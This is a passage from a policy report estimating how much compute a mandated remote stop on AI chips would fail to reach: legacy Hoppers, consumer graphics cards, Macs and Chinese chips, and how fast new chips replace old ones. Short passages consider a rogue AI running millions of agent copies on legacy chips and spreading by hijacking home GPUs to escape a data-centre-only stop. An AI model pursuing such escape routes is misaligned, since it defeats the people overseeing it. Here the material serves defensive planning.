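### Arithmetic speed and running agents

All these shares are calculated in H100e, which measures how fast a chip can do arithmetic. Epoch AI considers the unit most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the limit. Running a finished model as an agent makes different demands on the hardware. An agent works in many short turns, and at each turn the model must take account of everything so far, including its instructions, the files it has opened and the results of its earlier actions. To avoid reprocessing this text, the system stores intermediate results in a KV cache. With long tasks and many agents, the limit is often the size and speed of the chips' memory and of the links between them. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, finds that how a system manages this cache can determine whether it can handle such work at all.

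On November 9, 2026, Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. (Inference is the running of a trained model.) By this index, the world's capacity to run agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while 8-bit compute grew by a factor of 2.6. If nobody retired any chips that year, the chips in use at its start provided 38 percent (1/2.6) of the 8-bit compute at its end, but only 22 percent (1/4.6) of the capacity to run agents.

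A test by Artificial Analysis shows an even wider gap between two generations. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that each chip in Nvidia's GB300 system, a rack of 72 linked Blackwells, could support 57.5 agents at once, compared with 1.4 for an H200. That is about 41 times as many, although the newer chip does 8-bit arithmetic only about 2.5 times as fast.

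Nvidia had sold about 4.3 million Hoppers by late 2025, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* puts the number of GB300 chips at 1.5 million. Measured by arithmetic speed, the Hoppers provide 53 percent of the combined capacity, with 4.3 million H100 equivalents to the GB300s' 3.8 million. At the test's rates, the Hoppers could run 6 million agents and the GB300s 86 million, which lowers the Hoppers' share to 7 percent.

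That comparison probably overstates the gap for other kinds of work. The test used a large model of the sort that runs advanced agents, and the gap should be narrower for a smaller model that fits easily in an older chip's memory. Results also depend on tuning. AMD's MI355X supported 3,551 agents per megawatt, against 91,507 for the GB300, but Forkast notes that Artificial Analysis set up the AMD system itself, without a submission from AMD.

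A different unit could also change China's share. Nvidia sold about 1.5 million H20s, chips it slowed down to satisfy US export rules, and nearly all went to China. Each counts as 0.15 H100e, but the H20 has more memory than an H100, so it would count for more in a unit based on capacity to run agents.

The better unit depends on the emergency. The H100e is a reasonable guide to what remains if someone is secretly trying to train a new model, but the index is more relevant if a rogue AI is running many copies of itself as agents. A mandate on new chips would raise coverage faster as measured by the index, because legacy chips count for less in it. The legacy chips could still be dangerous, since the Hoppers alone could run those 6 million agents at once.

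## Estimating how fast new chips replace old ones

A mandate would not change the chips already in use, but their share of the world's AI compute would shrink as makers sold new chips and owners retired old ones. At the current pace, sales of new chips have by far the larger effect. If they keep growing as they have since 2024, legacy chips would provide only about 6 percent of AI compute three years after makers put a stop in every new chip. Nearly all of them would probably still be running, though, so their total compute would hardly have fallen.

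### Growth in sales

In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It had grown roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had only recently begun to ship its next generation, Rubin, and had reported no revenue from it for the quarter that ended in July.

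Other estimates are close to this one. Epoch AI calculated that the computing power installed in 2025 was 2.7 times the amount installed in 2024, and that the total from Nvidia's chips alone had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. An older estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year (90 percent range 2.7 to 4.1) came from a trend fitted to all sales since 2022, so the surge of 2023 raises it.

The growth comes partly from making more chips and partly from making each chip more powerful. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more TPUs than in the quarter before, and the combined computing power of the TPUs it shipped doubled. Legacy chips' share of total computing power would therefore fall even if factories stopped expanding. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip that first shipped about two years after the H100, has 2.5 times the H100's computing power. If makers sold the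 same number of chips every year and kept improving them at that pace, the computing power they sold would still grow about 1.6-fold a year.

A growth factor of 1.5 is therefore a reasonable low case. Flat sales would require something worse, such as a collapse in demand or an end to improvements in chip design. Growth of 2.5-fold a year cannot continue indefinitely. According to CNAS (2026), an American think tank, the leaders of AI companies consistently say that chip manufacturing capacity is the bottleneck. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, doubt that the trend will last beyond 2030, because AI chips would start to need a significant fraction of the world's electricity.

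### How long chips stay in use

The lifespan of an AI chip is harder to estimate than the growth in sales. Epoch AI says it is probably three to six years, but that the exact figures are controversial. A chip can leave service because it breaks or because its owner no longer finds it worth running.

Breakdowns alone would probably clear the legacy stock slowly. If 5 percent of the surviving chips failed each year (an invented rate) and nobody repaired them, 86 percent would still work after three years and 74 percent after six. Removing most of the stock within a few years would require a much higher failure rate.

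Whether an owner keeps an old chip depends on what it earns and what it costs to run, since the purchase price is already spent. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a data center needs roughly twice as much power as its chips alone. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs about $1,000 a year for a chip that cost around $25,000. The owner also pays for staff, repairs and space, but a chip that earns far too little to justify buying it can still be worth keeping.

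Old chips currently bring in a lot of money. CNAS cites analyses by Silicon Data and SemiAnalysis which found that renting an H100 cost more in 2026 than several years earlier. Computing power has historically become cheaper as more efficient chips came onto the market, but this time demand grew faster than efficiency. Some H100s are now about four years old, and their owners have little reason to switch them off.

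A shortage of electricity could change that, because an owner who cannot get more power can only expand by replacing inefficient chips. At full power, an A100 uses about 2.7 times as much electricity as a B200 for the same amount of 8-bit arithmetic, so replacing A100s would be attractive. An H100 uses only about 1.5 times as much. The newest systems have a much larger advantage in running agents, so owners who specialize in that work may retire their H100s sooner. But most owners will want to keep their old chips as long as the supply of new chips limits them more than the supply of electricity does.

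Depreciation schedules are a poor substitute for evidence of how long chips stay in use. A company that buys a server reports part of its cost as an expense in each year it expects to use it. A shorter schedule lowers reported profits in the early years, but it doesn't require the company to retire the server sooner. The company can keep running a fully depreciated server for as long as it earns more than it costs to run. The schedule can still indicate what the owner expects, and a company that shortened it might be planning to replace its machines earlier.

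Someone else may also buy and use a chip after its owner retires it. A mandate might itself keep old chips in use longer, because customers who disliked a remote stop would pay more for chips without one. Six years is therefore a safer lifespan to assume than three when projecting what an emergency stop would miss.

### The legacy share after a mandate

A simple model shows how growth and retirement combine. Suppose that the computing power sold per year grows by a constant factor g, that every chip lasts exactly L years, and that all chips sold after a certain date have a stop. The chips in use t years after that date are those sold in the previous L years. With continuous growth, their computing power is proportional to g<sup>t</sup> − g<sup>t−L</sup>. The legacy chips among them are those sold before the date, whose computing power is proportional to 1 − g<sup>t−L</sup>. Dividing the legacy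 amount by the total and simplifying gives

legacy share = (g<sup>−t</sup> − g<sup>−L</sup>) / (1 − g<sup>−L</sup>)

for any time up to L years, after which no legacy chips remain. With flat sales, where g is 1, the share falls in a straight line and equals 1 − t/L.

If chips last six years and growth is 2.5-fold a year, g<sup>−3</sup> is 0.064 and g<sup>−6</sup> is 0.004. The legacy share three years after the date is then 0.060 divided by 0.996, or about 6 percent. The table gives the share for other times and growth rates.

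| Years after the date | 2.5-fold growth | 1.5-fold growth | Flat sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 63% | 83% |
| 2 | 16% | 39% | 67% |
| 3 | 6% | 23% | 50% |
| 4 | 2% | 12% | 33% |
| 5 | 1% | 5% | 17% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When sales grow quickly, uncertainty about how long chips last has little effect on old chips' share of the total. At 2.5-fold growth, old chips would make up 10 percent of the total after two years if chips lasted three years, and 16 percent if they lasted six. After three years, they would make up 6.0 percent if chips lasted six years and 6.4 percent if chips never wore out. But with flat sales, their share after two years would be 33 percent if chips lasted three years and 67 percent if they lasted six.

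Coverage also depends on how many of the new chips comply:

coverage = compliant share of new sales × (1 − legacy share)

If 90 percent of the computing power sold after the date has a working stop, coverage after three years is about 85 percent at 2.5-fold growth, 69 percent at 1.5-fold growth and 45 percent with flat sales. It can never exceed 90 percent. A mandate that bound only Nvidia, which provides about 65 percent of AI compute, would cover about 61 percent after three years of fast growth, and coverage would then rise by only a few points. These figures also assume that every compliant chip has its stop switched on and that the authority can trigger it in time.

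The model is less accurate when growth changes, because it applies the same growth factor to the years before and after the date. Sales have grown very fast until now. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the stock equals only about 1.1 years of sales at the current rate, compared with more than two years if sales had always grown 1.5-fold. If growth slowed from the date onward, the stock would therefore start out younger and smaller relative to sales than in the columns for slow growth, and the legacy share would fall faster than those columns suggest.

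### The amount of legacy compute

Suppose a mandate took full effect on January 1, 2027. If the estimate of 42 million H100e for September 2026 is right and growth continues, makers will have sold about 53 million H100e by that date, all without an emergency stop. They would then be selling new chips at a rate of about 48 million H100e a year.

More than 60 percent of the legacy compute would be less than a year old when the mandate took effect. Epoch AI's sales estimates come to about 0.3 million H100e for 2022, 1.3 million for 2023 and 5.3 million for 2024. Subtracting these from the total of 20 million at the end of 2025 leaves about 13 million for 2025, and the figure for 2026 is about 33 million. The table shows how much would remain at the end of each year if every chip lasted exactly three or six years.

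| End of year | Legacy compute, three-year life (millions of H100e) | Legacy compute, six-year life (millions of H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 51 | 53 |
| 2027 | 46 | 53 |
| 2028 | 33 | 53 |
| 2029 | 0 | 51 |
| 2030 | 0 | 46 |
| 2031 | 0 | 33 |
| 2032 | 0 | 0 |

Chip lifetime matters a great deal here. Under fast growth, the legacy share at the end of 2029 would be either zero or about 6 percent, depending on the lifetime assumed. The higher figure would be 51 million H100e, about 30 times what OpenAI had for all its work at the end of 2025. The actual decline would be smoother, because some chips fail early and others run for longer than six years.

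The compute left running includes both old chips and new chips that don't comply. The next table combines the two for the end of 2029, assuming a six-year chip life and 90 percent compliance. It uses estimated sales for each past year, so its results differ slightly from the formula's at 2.5-fold growth and considerably at lower growth.

| Yearly growth from January 2027 | New compute sold (millions of H100e) | Legacy share | Coverage | Compute left running (millions of H100e) |
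|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 770 | 6% | 84% | 130 |
| 1.5-fold | 280 | 15% | 76% | 80 |
| None | 145 | 26% | 67% | 65 |

Fast growth produces the highest coverage but also leaves the most compute running. New chips without a stop would total 77 million H100e, more than all the legacy chips combined, so an authority would gain more from improving compliance than from finding old hardware. With flat sales, legacy chips would account for more than three times as much compute as the new chips that escaped the mandate.

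Delaying the mandate has a similar effect, which the formula does not show. At 2.5-fold growth, the legacy share three years after a mandate takes full effect is 6 percent whether the mandate starts in 2027 or 2028. But makers would sell about 79 million H100e in 2027, so a one-year delay would raise the initial legacy stock from 53 million to 132 million. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes, without giving figures, that the longer the hardware takes to develop, the larger the pool of chips without it.

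*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) treats legacy chips as less of a problem. It argues that rules for AI hardware need only cover new production, because the share of chips not covered then falls as new ones spread. It compares this to the phase-outs of leaded gasoline and ozone-damaging CFCs, both of which took years while new products had to meet stricter standards.

The comparison works well for harms that grow with the total. Halving the amount of leaded gasoline burned removes roughly half of the lead. But a rogue AI might need only a certain amount of compute to keep running or carry out an attack. If the amount of compute the stop can't reach stays the same, its shrinking share of the world's total offers little protection. The share matters more if defenders run AI systems on the remaining chips, since an opponent confined to 6 percent of the world's compute would be at a severe disadvantage.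 But a general stop would also switch off many of the defenders' chips.

Better software also makes old chips more useful. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 two years later. If the trend continued for three years after a mandate, training a model of a given ability on legacy chips would take about a twenty-seventh of the compute, while the number of those chips would have fallen by only a few percent.

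### The wait for the first compliant chip

A start date of January 2027 is unrealistic because no maker has a suitable chip ready. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Aarne, Fist and Withers, gives the development time of 18 months to four years mentioned earlier. Many of the components already exist, and the main difficulty is preventing tampering or at least making it visible to an inspector. Ansari attributes a further four years for deployment to the same researchers, which brings the total to between five and a half and eight years.

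Petrie and Aarne arrive at a similar range. They roughly guess that changing the designs of all leading accelerators would take one to four years. They then add 2.7 to 3.9 years, based on an Epoch AI analysis, for older chips to stop being useful for developing the most advanced models.

*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forecasting essay written around the start of 2026, gives a more pessimistic estimate. It takes the CNAS study to mean that fully tamper-proof chips would need four to eight years of development. It subtracts about a year for progress since the study and adds three to five years to replace the chips in major data centers. The result is wide deployment by about 2032 to 2037, which the essay presents as feasible rather than likely. These dates are later partly because the essay uses a stricter security standard, requiring chips that could withstand attack by a hostile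 state.

| Source | Development (years) | Replacement of old chips (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, with deployment time from Ansari | 1.5–4 | 4 | 5.5–8 |
| Petrie and Aarne | 1–4 | 2.7–3.9 | 3.7–7.9 |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | – | – | 2–5 |
| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* | 3–7 | 3–5 | 6–12 |

The agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because Aarne worked on two of them and the forecasting essay starts from the CNAS figures. All of them also depend on firms working seriously on the problem, which has not happened. Petrie and Aarne describe secure add-on processors called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, and their 2025 design goals included being ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. But the essay found no active projects on them.

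Four years for deployment is somewhat cautious at the current rate of growth. If "wide" deployment means that legacy chips provide at most a tenth of AI compute, and chips last six years, the formula gives about two and a half years at 2.5-fold annual growth, a little over four years at 1.5-fold growth, and almost five and a half years with flat sales. Four years therefore fits growth of about 1.6-fold a year, close to what better chips alone would provide if makers sold the same number each year. Petrie and Aarne's range of 2.7 to 3.9 years corresponds to a legacy share of 8 percent down to 2 percent at 2.5-fold growth.

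The formula is also too optimistic in one respect, because it assumes that sales of old chips stop overnight. Older generations of Nvidia chips have typically taken about four years from their introduction to fall below half of the total computing power of all Nvidia chips. In the model, old chips reach that point about ten months after sales stop. Most of the difference arises because a generation spends its first years as the newest product and keeps selling for a while after its successor appears.

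Nvidia's move from Hopper to Blackwell shows how long the overlap might last if a mandate applied only to new designs. Blackwell chips made up about 41 percent of the AI compute Nvidia sold in the last quarter of 2024, their first quarter on sale, and 77, 87 and 95 percent in the next three quarters. At that pace, nearly all the compute a maker sold would be compliant about a year after its first compliant chip. Adding that year to the two and a half years from the formula gives about three and a half years, close to the four that Ansari cites. But customers wanted Blackwells because they were faster. They might switch more slowly to chips with a remote stop unless the law also banned sales of older designs after a set date.

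Nvidia introduces a new data center architecture every one to two years, so a stop that narrowly missed one generation would have to wait for the next. Petrie and Aarne mention reports that a major architecture change takes Nvidia three years from design to rollout, and Petrie's embedded off-switch would have to go through that whole process. A licence check in firmware would be much faster to develop, but easier to defeat. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) roughly estimates three months for a proof of concept and six for a more robust version.

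Legacy chips keep accumulating while firms develop the new hardware, and only afterward can the mandate begin to shrink their share of the stock. If firms started work in January 2027, every new chip had a stop as soon as development ended, and chips lasted six years, as before, the stock at the end of development would be as follows:

| Yearly growth from January 2027 | Legacy compute after 18 months of development (millions of H100e) | Legacy compute after four years (millions of H100e) |
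|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 210 | 2,100 |
| 1.5-fold | 150 | 530 |
| None | 125 | 240 |

The largest figure, 2.1 billion H100e, is hard to believe. At the efficiency of a B200, that many would need about 2,000 gigawatts, the output of some 2,000 large nuclear reactors. Newer chips will use less electricity for the same work, but growth would probably still have to slow well before 2031. Even if sales stopped growing in January 2027, the legacy stock would more than quadruple during four years of development.

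## Adding consumer graphics cards and personal computers

Gaming cards, workstations and personal computers hold very roughly 18 million H100e (plausibly 12 to 29 million) that the data-center counts leave out. That would add more than 40 percent to the 42 million H100e estimated for September 2026. Much of this computing power has little use for the most advanced AI, because the cards have little memory and slow links to one another. But a capable small model now fits on a single card, and a stop confined to data-center chips would not reach it.

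### How many cards and how much arithmetic

Nobody publishes a count of graphics cards in use, so the estimate has to start from sales. Jon Peddie Research, a market research firm, tracks shipments of the removable cards used in desktop computers, and reported 12.5 million for the second quarter of 2026 in *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*. Shipments were 8.7 million and 9.5 million in the first two quarters of 2024, according to a summary on TechPowerUp. The firm's quarterly figures, with a guess for two missing quarters, add up to about 100 million cards shipped from January 2024 to June 2026.

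Older cards and gaming laptops add to that. Peddie forecasts that 193 million desktop cards will be in use by 2030, but the firm's forecasts change a lot. Peddie (2025), in *Global add-in board market*, expected 152 million by 2029. A reasonable assumption for today is 200 million gaming-class GPUs, including those in laptops, though the true number could be anywhere from 150 to 300 million. Most other personal computers have only a small graphics unit inside the main processor, which adds little.

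Valve, which runs the online game store Steam, surveys its users' hardware every month. To estimate how powerful these cards are, the table applies the survey's November 2026 memory shares, as reported in HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026), to 200 million GPUs. The average power of each group is a rough assumption based on the specifications of common cards. Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, performs up to 838 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 0.42 H100e. The mid-range RTX 5070 is equivalent to about 0.12 H100e and the older RTX 4060 to about 0.06.

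| Graphics memory | Share of surveyed computers | GPUs (millions) | Assumed H100e per GPU | Total H100e (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 GB | 2.3% | 5 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| 16 GB | 17.1% | 34 | 0.15 | 5.1 |
| 12 GB | 20.8% | 42 | 0.10 | 4.2 |
| 8 GB | 35.0% | 70 | 0.06 | 4.2 |
| Other sizes | 24.8% | 50 | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| Total | 100% | 200 | 0.08 | 16 |

With 150 to 300 million GPUs, the total would be 12 to 24 million H100e. The assumed averages could also be wrong, so 10 to 25 million is a fairer range.

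Steam's survey is noisy. One edition shows the RTX 5070 gaining 2.3 percentage points in a month to reach 5.86 percent of computers. *The RTX 5070 is now the most popular GPU on Steam* (Murtaza, 2026) dates that figure to September. By November the card's share was 3.68 percent. Owners cannot have thrown away more than a third of these cards in two months, so the sample must have changed. *Why Steam's 16GB VRAM Milestone Tells Only Part Of The GPU Story* (Lilly, 2026) had already warned in August that an apparent move to cards with more memory might be a quirk of the data. The survey also covers only Steam users, who play games and so probably have better cards than other computer owners.

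Sales revenue provides a separate check on the table's total of 16 million H100e. Peddie values the 12 million desktop cards shipped in the third quarter of 2025 at $8.8 billion. If every dollar bought as much arithmetic as it does in an RTX 5070 at its $550 list price, those cards came to 2 million H100e, and two years of sales at that rate would match the table's total. The table may be somewhat low, although cards sold in 2024 gave less arithmetic per dollar and buyers have often paid well over the list price.

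The consumer business looks much smaller when measured by revenue. Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) calculates that only about $8.2 billion of this came from outside data centers. Nvidia now reports that remainder as "Edge Computing" (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026). But gaming cards provide far more computing power per dollar. At list price, RTX 5070s cost about $4,400 per H100e, while an H100 costs around $25,000. Estimating the consumer share of AI compute from revenue would therefore give a figure several times too low.

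Workstations and Macs add less. NVIDIA reported $760 million of revenue from professional graphics in the quarter to October 2025. Its top workstation card, the RTX Pro 6000, costs roughly $8,500 and provides about half an H100e. At that price, a quarter's revenue would buy 45,000 H100e. Even several years of sales, including cheaper cards, probably come to no more than 2 million H100e. Apple has sold more than 20 million Macs a year since it began using its own processors in late 2020. If 120 million of these are still in use and each is worth 0.01 to 0.015 H100e, they add between 1 and 2 million H100e. Phones and game consoles would add more, but they are even less suited to running large models.

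Consumer hardware now provides about 30 percent of the world's AI compute by this estimate, but that share will probably fall. If consumer hardware grows by 10 million H100e a year and nobody retires any of it, it will total 48 million H100e at the end of 2029. That would be about 6 percent of the world's AI compute if data-center sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, or about 20 percent if those sales stayed flat.

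### Memory and slow links

No gaming card has enough memory to hold the weights of the largest models. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters (Intelligibberish, 2026). Developers often compress weights to four bits each, or half a byte, with a modest loss of quality. At that size, Kimi K2.6's weights take up 500 GB.

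An RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory, so the weights alone would fill 16 cards. The system also needs room for the KV cache (stored intermediate results), so in practice it takes about 20. Twenty cards have the arithmetic throughput of 8.4 H100s. A standard data-center server with eight B200s has about 1,400 GB of memory, more than enough to hold the whole model.

The simplest way to split the model is to give each card a block of consecutive layers. Producing each token, a fragment of text, then requires a pass through all 20 cards in turn. Each card sends only about 14 kilobytes to the next, which causes little delay when the cards are in one room with good network cables. Kimi K2.6 uses about 32 billion of its parameters for each token, which is 16 GB of compressed weights. An RTX 5090 can read nearly 1,800 GB per second from its memory, so in theory the cards could produce about 100 tokens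 per second for one user. The cards would cost $50,000 at $2,500 each and draw more than 11 kilowatts at full load, so a determined hobbyist or a small company could run the model this way.

If each card were in a different home and each message took 30 milliseconds to cross the internet, the 20 messages needed for each token would take 0.6 seconds, and the user would get fewer than two tokens per second. The chain could serve many conversations at once to keep the cards busy, but a typical home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second could pass on only about 170 tokens per second across all of them. Reading is a bigger problem for agents. If an agent opened files containing 100,000 tokens, each home would have to upload 1.4 GB, and the agent would wait about ten minutes before starting its reply. The chain would also break whenever an owner switched off a computer or started a game.

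Another method divides every layer among all the cards, so they work at the same time. The cards must then exchange results around 120 times per token. At 30 milliseconds per exchange, that takes 3.6 seconds. This method needs the fast links found in data centers. A B200 can send 900 GB per second to neighboring chips over Nvidia's own connection, while an RTX 5090 has only the computer's ordinary expansion slot, at about 64 GB per second.

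The H100e can also understate what a machine can do, as with Apple's computers. The main processor and graphics unit of a Mac share one pool of memory, and in 2025 Apple began selling a desktop, the Mac Studio, with up to 512 GB. Its graphics unit has only a few hundredths of the computing power of an H100. Yet two of these machines can hold all of Kimi K2.6, which would otherwise take 16 to 20 gaming cards, and their memory is fast enough in theory to generate about 50 tokens per second. They process long prompts slowly because their graphics units have so little computing power. At 30 trillion operations per second, a 100,000-token prompt would take at least three and a half minutes.

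### What one card can run

Small models can run on a single card, so they don't need links between cards. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up 13.5 GB at four bits per weight, which leaves 18 GB of an RTX 5090's memory for the KV cache. The card can read all the weights about 130 times per second, which limits it to roughly 130 tokens per second for one user. The model also fits on 24 GB cards and, with little room to spare, on some 16 GB cards. If 200 million GPUs are in use, around 40 million have at least 16 GB, and together they amount to 6 to 7 million H100e. Cards with 8 GB can run only smaller and weaker models.

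Alibaba's Qwen models are among the best of this size. In May 2026, Intelligibberish ranked Qwen 3.6 first for single consumer cards. It found that DeepSeek's V4-Flash, sold as a lighter model, was still too large for one card. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio make it easy to run compressed models at home, where no cloud company can monitor them.

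In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that could run on a single RTX 5090 matched the scores the best models overall had reached 6 to 12 months earlier. It compared them on exam-style questions and user votes, among other measures, but cautioned that the lag in real work may be longer because developers tend to tune small models for particular benchmarks. Open-weight models of any size are closer to the frontier, and Epoch AI found that they trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in the first months of 2026.

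A 2026 forecast implies a longer lag for single cards. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) predicted that a model running on one RTX 5090 would match GLM 5.2, then among the strongest open-weight models, in roughly 18 months. Open models trail closed ones by four months, so a single card would be nearly two years behind the frontier. That is about twice the upper end of Epoch AI's range, perhaps because small models can match larger ones more easily on exam questions than on long agentic tasks.

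Even two years is short at the present rate of progress. In August 2026, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's models so profitable. Those models need servers today. If Osman is right, models of similar capability will run on a gaming card around the start of 2028, before a hardware mandate begun now would have covered most data-center chips. The card would be one people already own, so its H100e would stay the same while the models it could run became much more capable.

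### Training over the internet

Gaming cards are much less useful for training large models. During training, a computer must store the weights, corrections to them and running averages of past corrections, which together take about 16 bytes per parameter in a common setup. An RTX 5090 can therefore train a model of at most 2 billion parameters by itself. A model with 72 billion parameters would need at least 36 of these cards just to hold one copy of this data. Many Nvidia gaming cards also run at half their peak 8-bit speed when they use the more precise addition that training usually requires.

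Machines that train a model together must also share their corrections. For a model with 10 billion parameters, one set of corrections is about 20 GB, which takes more than two hours to send over a 20-megabit home connection. In ordinary training, the machines share corrections at every step, thousands of times in all. With newer methods, each group of machines trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups combine their results in compressed form.

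Prime Intellect, an American startup, used such a method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens. Up to 14 groups of machines on three continents took part at a time. The groups combined their results once every 100 steps and compressed them to a quarter of their size, which cut the traffic 400-fold. The GPUs spent 83 percent of their time computing when the groups were spread around the world and 96 percent when they were all in the United States.

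In March 2026, the Templar project presented a larger run, Covenant-72B, which trained a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, it needed about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, eight times as many as INTELLECT-1 but only about a thousandth as many as the largest training runs of 2025. Both projects linked small groups of data-center GPUs, with fast connections within each group. They show that people can train mid-sized models without one large data center, which matters for legacy H100s scattered among many owners, but they don't show that thousands of gaming cards in separate homes could do the same.

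### Whether a mandate should include them

A stop in every gaming card would have to work in hundreds of millions of homes. Because a chip with Petrie's embedded off-switch needs new permission after every loss of power, a home computer would need approval each time its owner switched it on. If 200 million cards started once a day, the authority would have to approve about 2,300 starts per second on average. Large websites handle more traffic than that, but if one request in a thousand failed, 200,000 cards a day would not work. A computer without an internet connection would never get permission.

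A command-based stop would avoid these daily failures, but anyone could escape it by unplugging the network cable. Nvidia's objection to a single point of failure would also be stronger, because a stolen key could disable hundreds of millions of computers, including medical equipment.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* argues that regulating the handful of companies at the frontier is easier and fairer than regulating the many startups and academics who also use AI hardware, which is a reason to leave ordinary owners alone. The frontier companies each spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more and typically train on more than 100,000 H100s or similar chips. Data-center AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule limited to them would affect few other products.

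Consumer cards also stay in use for years, which would delay any benefit from including them. In early 2026, 1.68 percent of the computers Steam surveyed still had a GTX 1060, a card from 2016. Only 0.37 percent had an RTX 5090, slightly fewer than had an RTX 3090, a card from 2020. If cards lasted ten years and sales were flat, half of those in use would still lack a stop five years after all new cards started to include one.

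One argument against exempting consumer graphics cards is that some buyers already use them in place of data-center chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* reports that, to save money or get around export controls, customers have bought gaming cards in large numbers and connected them to train AI models, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service. A stop that applied only to data-center chips would give buyers another reason to do this. Matching the arithmetic performance of 10,000 H100s would take about 24,000 RTX 5090s. At $2,500 each, these would cost $60 million, compared with $250 million for the H100s, though they would use nearly twice as much electricity and have much slower links.

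Manufacturers are also making consumer graphics cards harder to distinguish from AI hardware. In March 2026 AMD launched a version of its Radeon graphics card for AI workstations and two more for server racks, and PCWorld (2026) expected Intel to release similar cards aimed at running language models. Nvidia's RTX 5090 and RTX Pro 6000 use the same chip with different amounts of memory. A law that classified cards by how they were marketed could therefore cover one card and exempt another with nearly identical hardware.

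A second argument is that an AI system could spread by breaking into home computers. If it took over 1 percent of the cards with at least 16 GB of memory, it would have about 400,000 cards, each able to run a copy of a small model. Slow connections between them would hardly matter, because the copies could work separately and exchange only short messages. Whether they could do serious damage depends mainly on how capable small models become, but a stop that covered only data centers would not reach them.

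The case for exempting ordinary gaming cards from a mandate written now is stronger than the case for covering them. Including them would cause daily failures for people who pose no threat, and the stop would take many years to reach most cards. Officials would do better to count small models on home computers in their estimate of what the stop would miss, and to plan other defenses, such as removing the malware from infected machines.

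The exemption could be limited to some consumer products, such as cards with less than 32 GB of memory. The requirement would then cover the RTX 5090, AMD's and Intel's larger workstation cards and the biggest Macs, but would not affect almost all gamers. Buyers would also look for ways around this limit. Workshops in China already rebuild 24 GB RTX 4090s with 48 GB. A rule on bulk purchases would more directly address the use of gaming cards in data centers, since no household needs a thousand of them. Both limits would need regular revision as small models improved, and neither would affect cards people already own.

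## Adding chips from Huawei and other makers outside US control

Chinese companies will make about 3 percent of the data-center AI compute sold in 2026, so a US law covering every American chip designer could reach up to 97 percent of the new supply. By 2030 the Chinese share could be anywhere from 1 to 16 percent. A shortage of advanced memory limits the Chinese makers more than a lack of customers does. A US-controlled emergency stop would worry some foreign buyers, but export controls and China's industrial policy have so far done far more to move buyers away from American chips.

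### What Chinese makers produce

Huawei is the largest of these makers. Epoch AI estimates that it produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026. Most of the 2025 chips were Ascend 910Cs, each equivalent to about 0.77 H100e, so that year's output was roughly half a million H100e. About 132,000 H100e shipped in the last quarter, some 3 percent of the worldwide sales in Epoch AI's database. The estimate for 2026 is 880,000 H100e, less than 4 percent of the 23 million estimated for Nvidia. Even at the extremes of Epoch's ranges, Huawei's output is no more than 6 percent of Nvidia's.

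Huawei's forecasts, as reported in the press, fit these figures. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion. Revenue would grow 60 percent while the number of chips grew 88 percent, which is plausible if the new models with simpler memory sell for less.

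Chinese makers delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*, so Huawei made about half of them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that all the Chinese AI chips sold in recent years total 904,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei's share of this computing power is larger, at 77 percent. The next nine makers shipped almost as many chips as Huawei, about 1.2 million, but these averaged only 0.17 H100e each. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head sold 470,000 (70,500 H100e) and AI chip specialist Cambricon sold 170,000 (44,000 H100e).

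At that average, the makers other than Huawei produced about 150,000 H100e in 2025. If their output grows as fast as Huawei's, they will produce about 250,000 in 2026, which brings the Chinese total to 1.1 million H100e.

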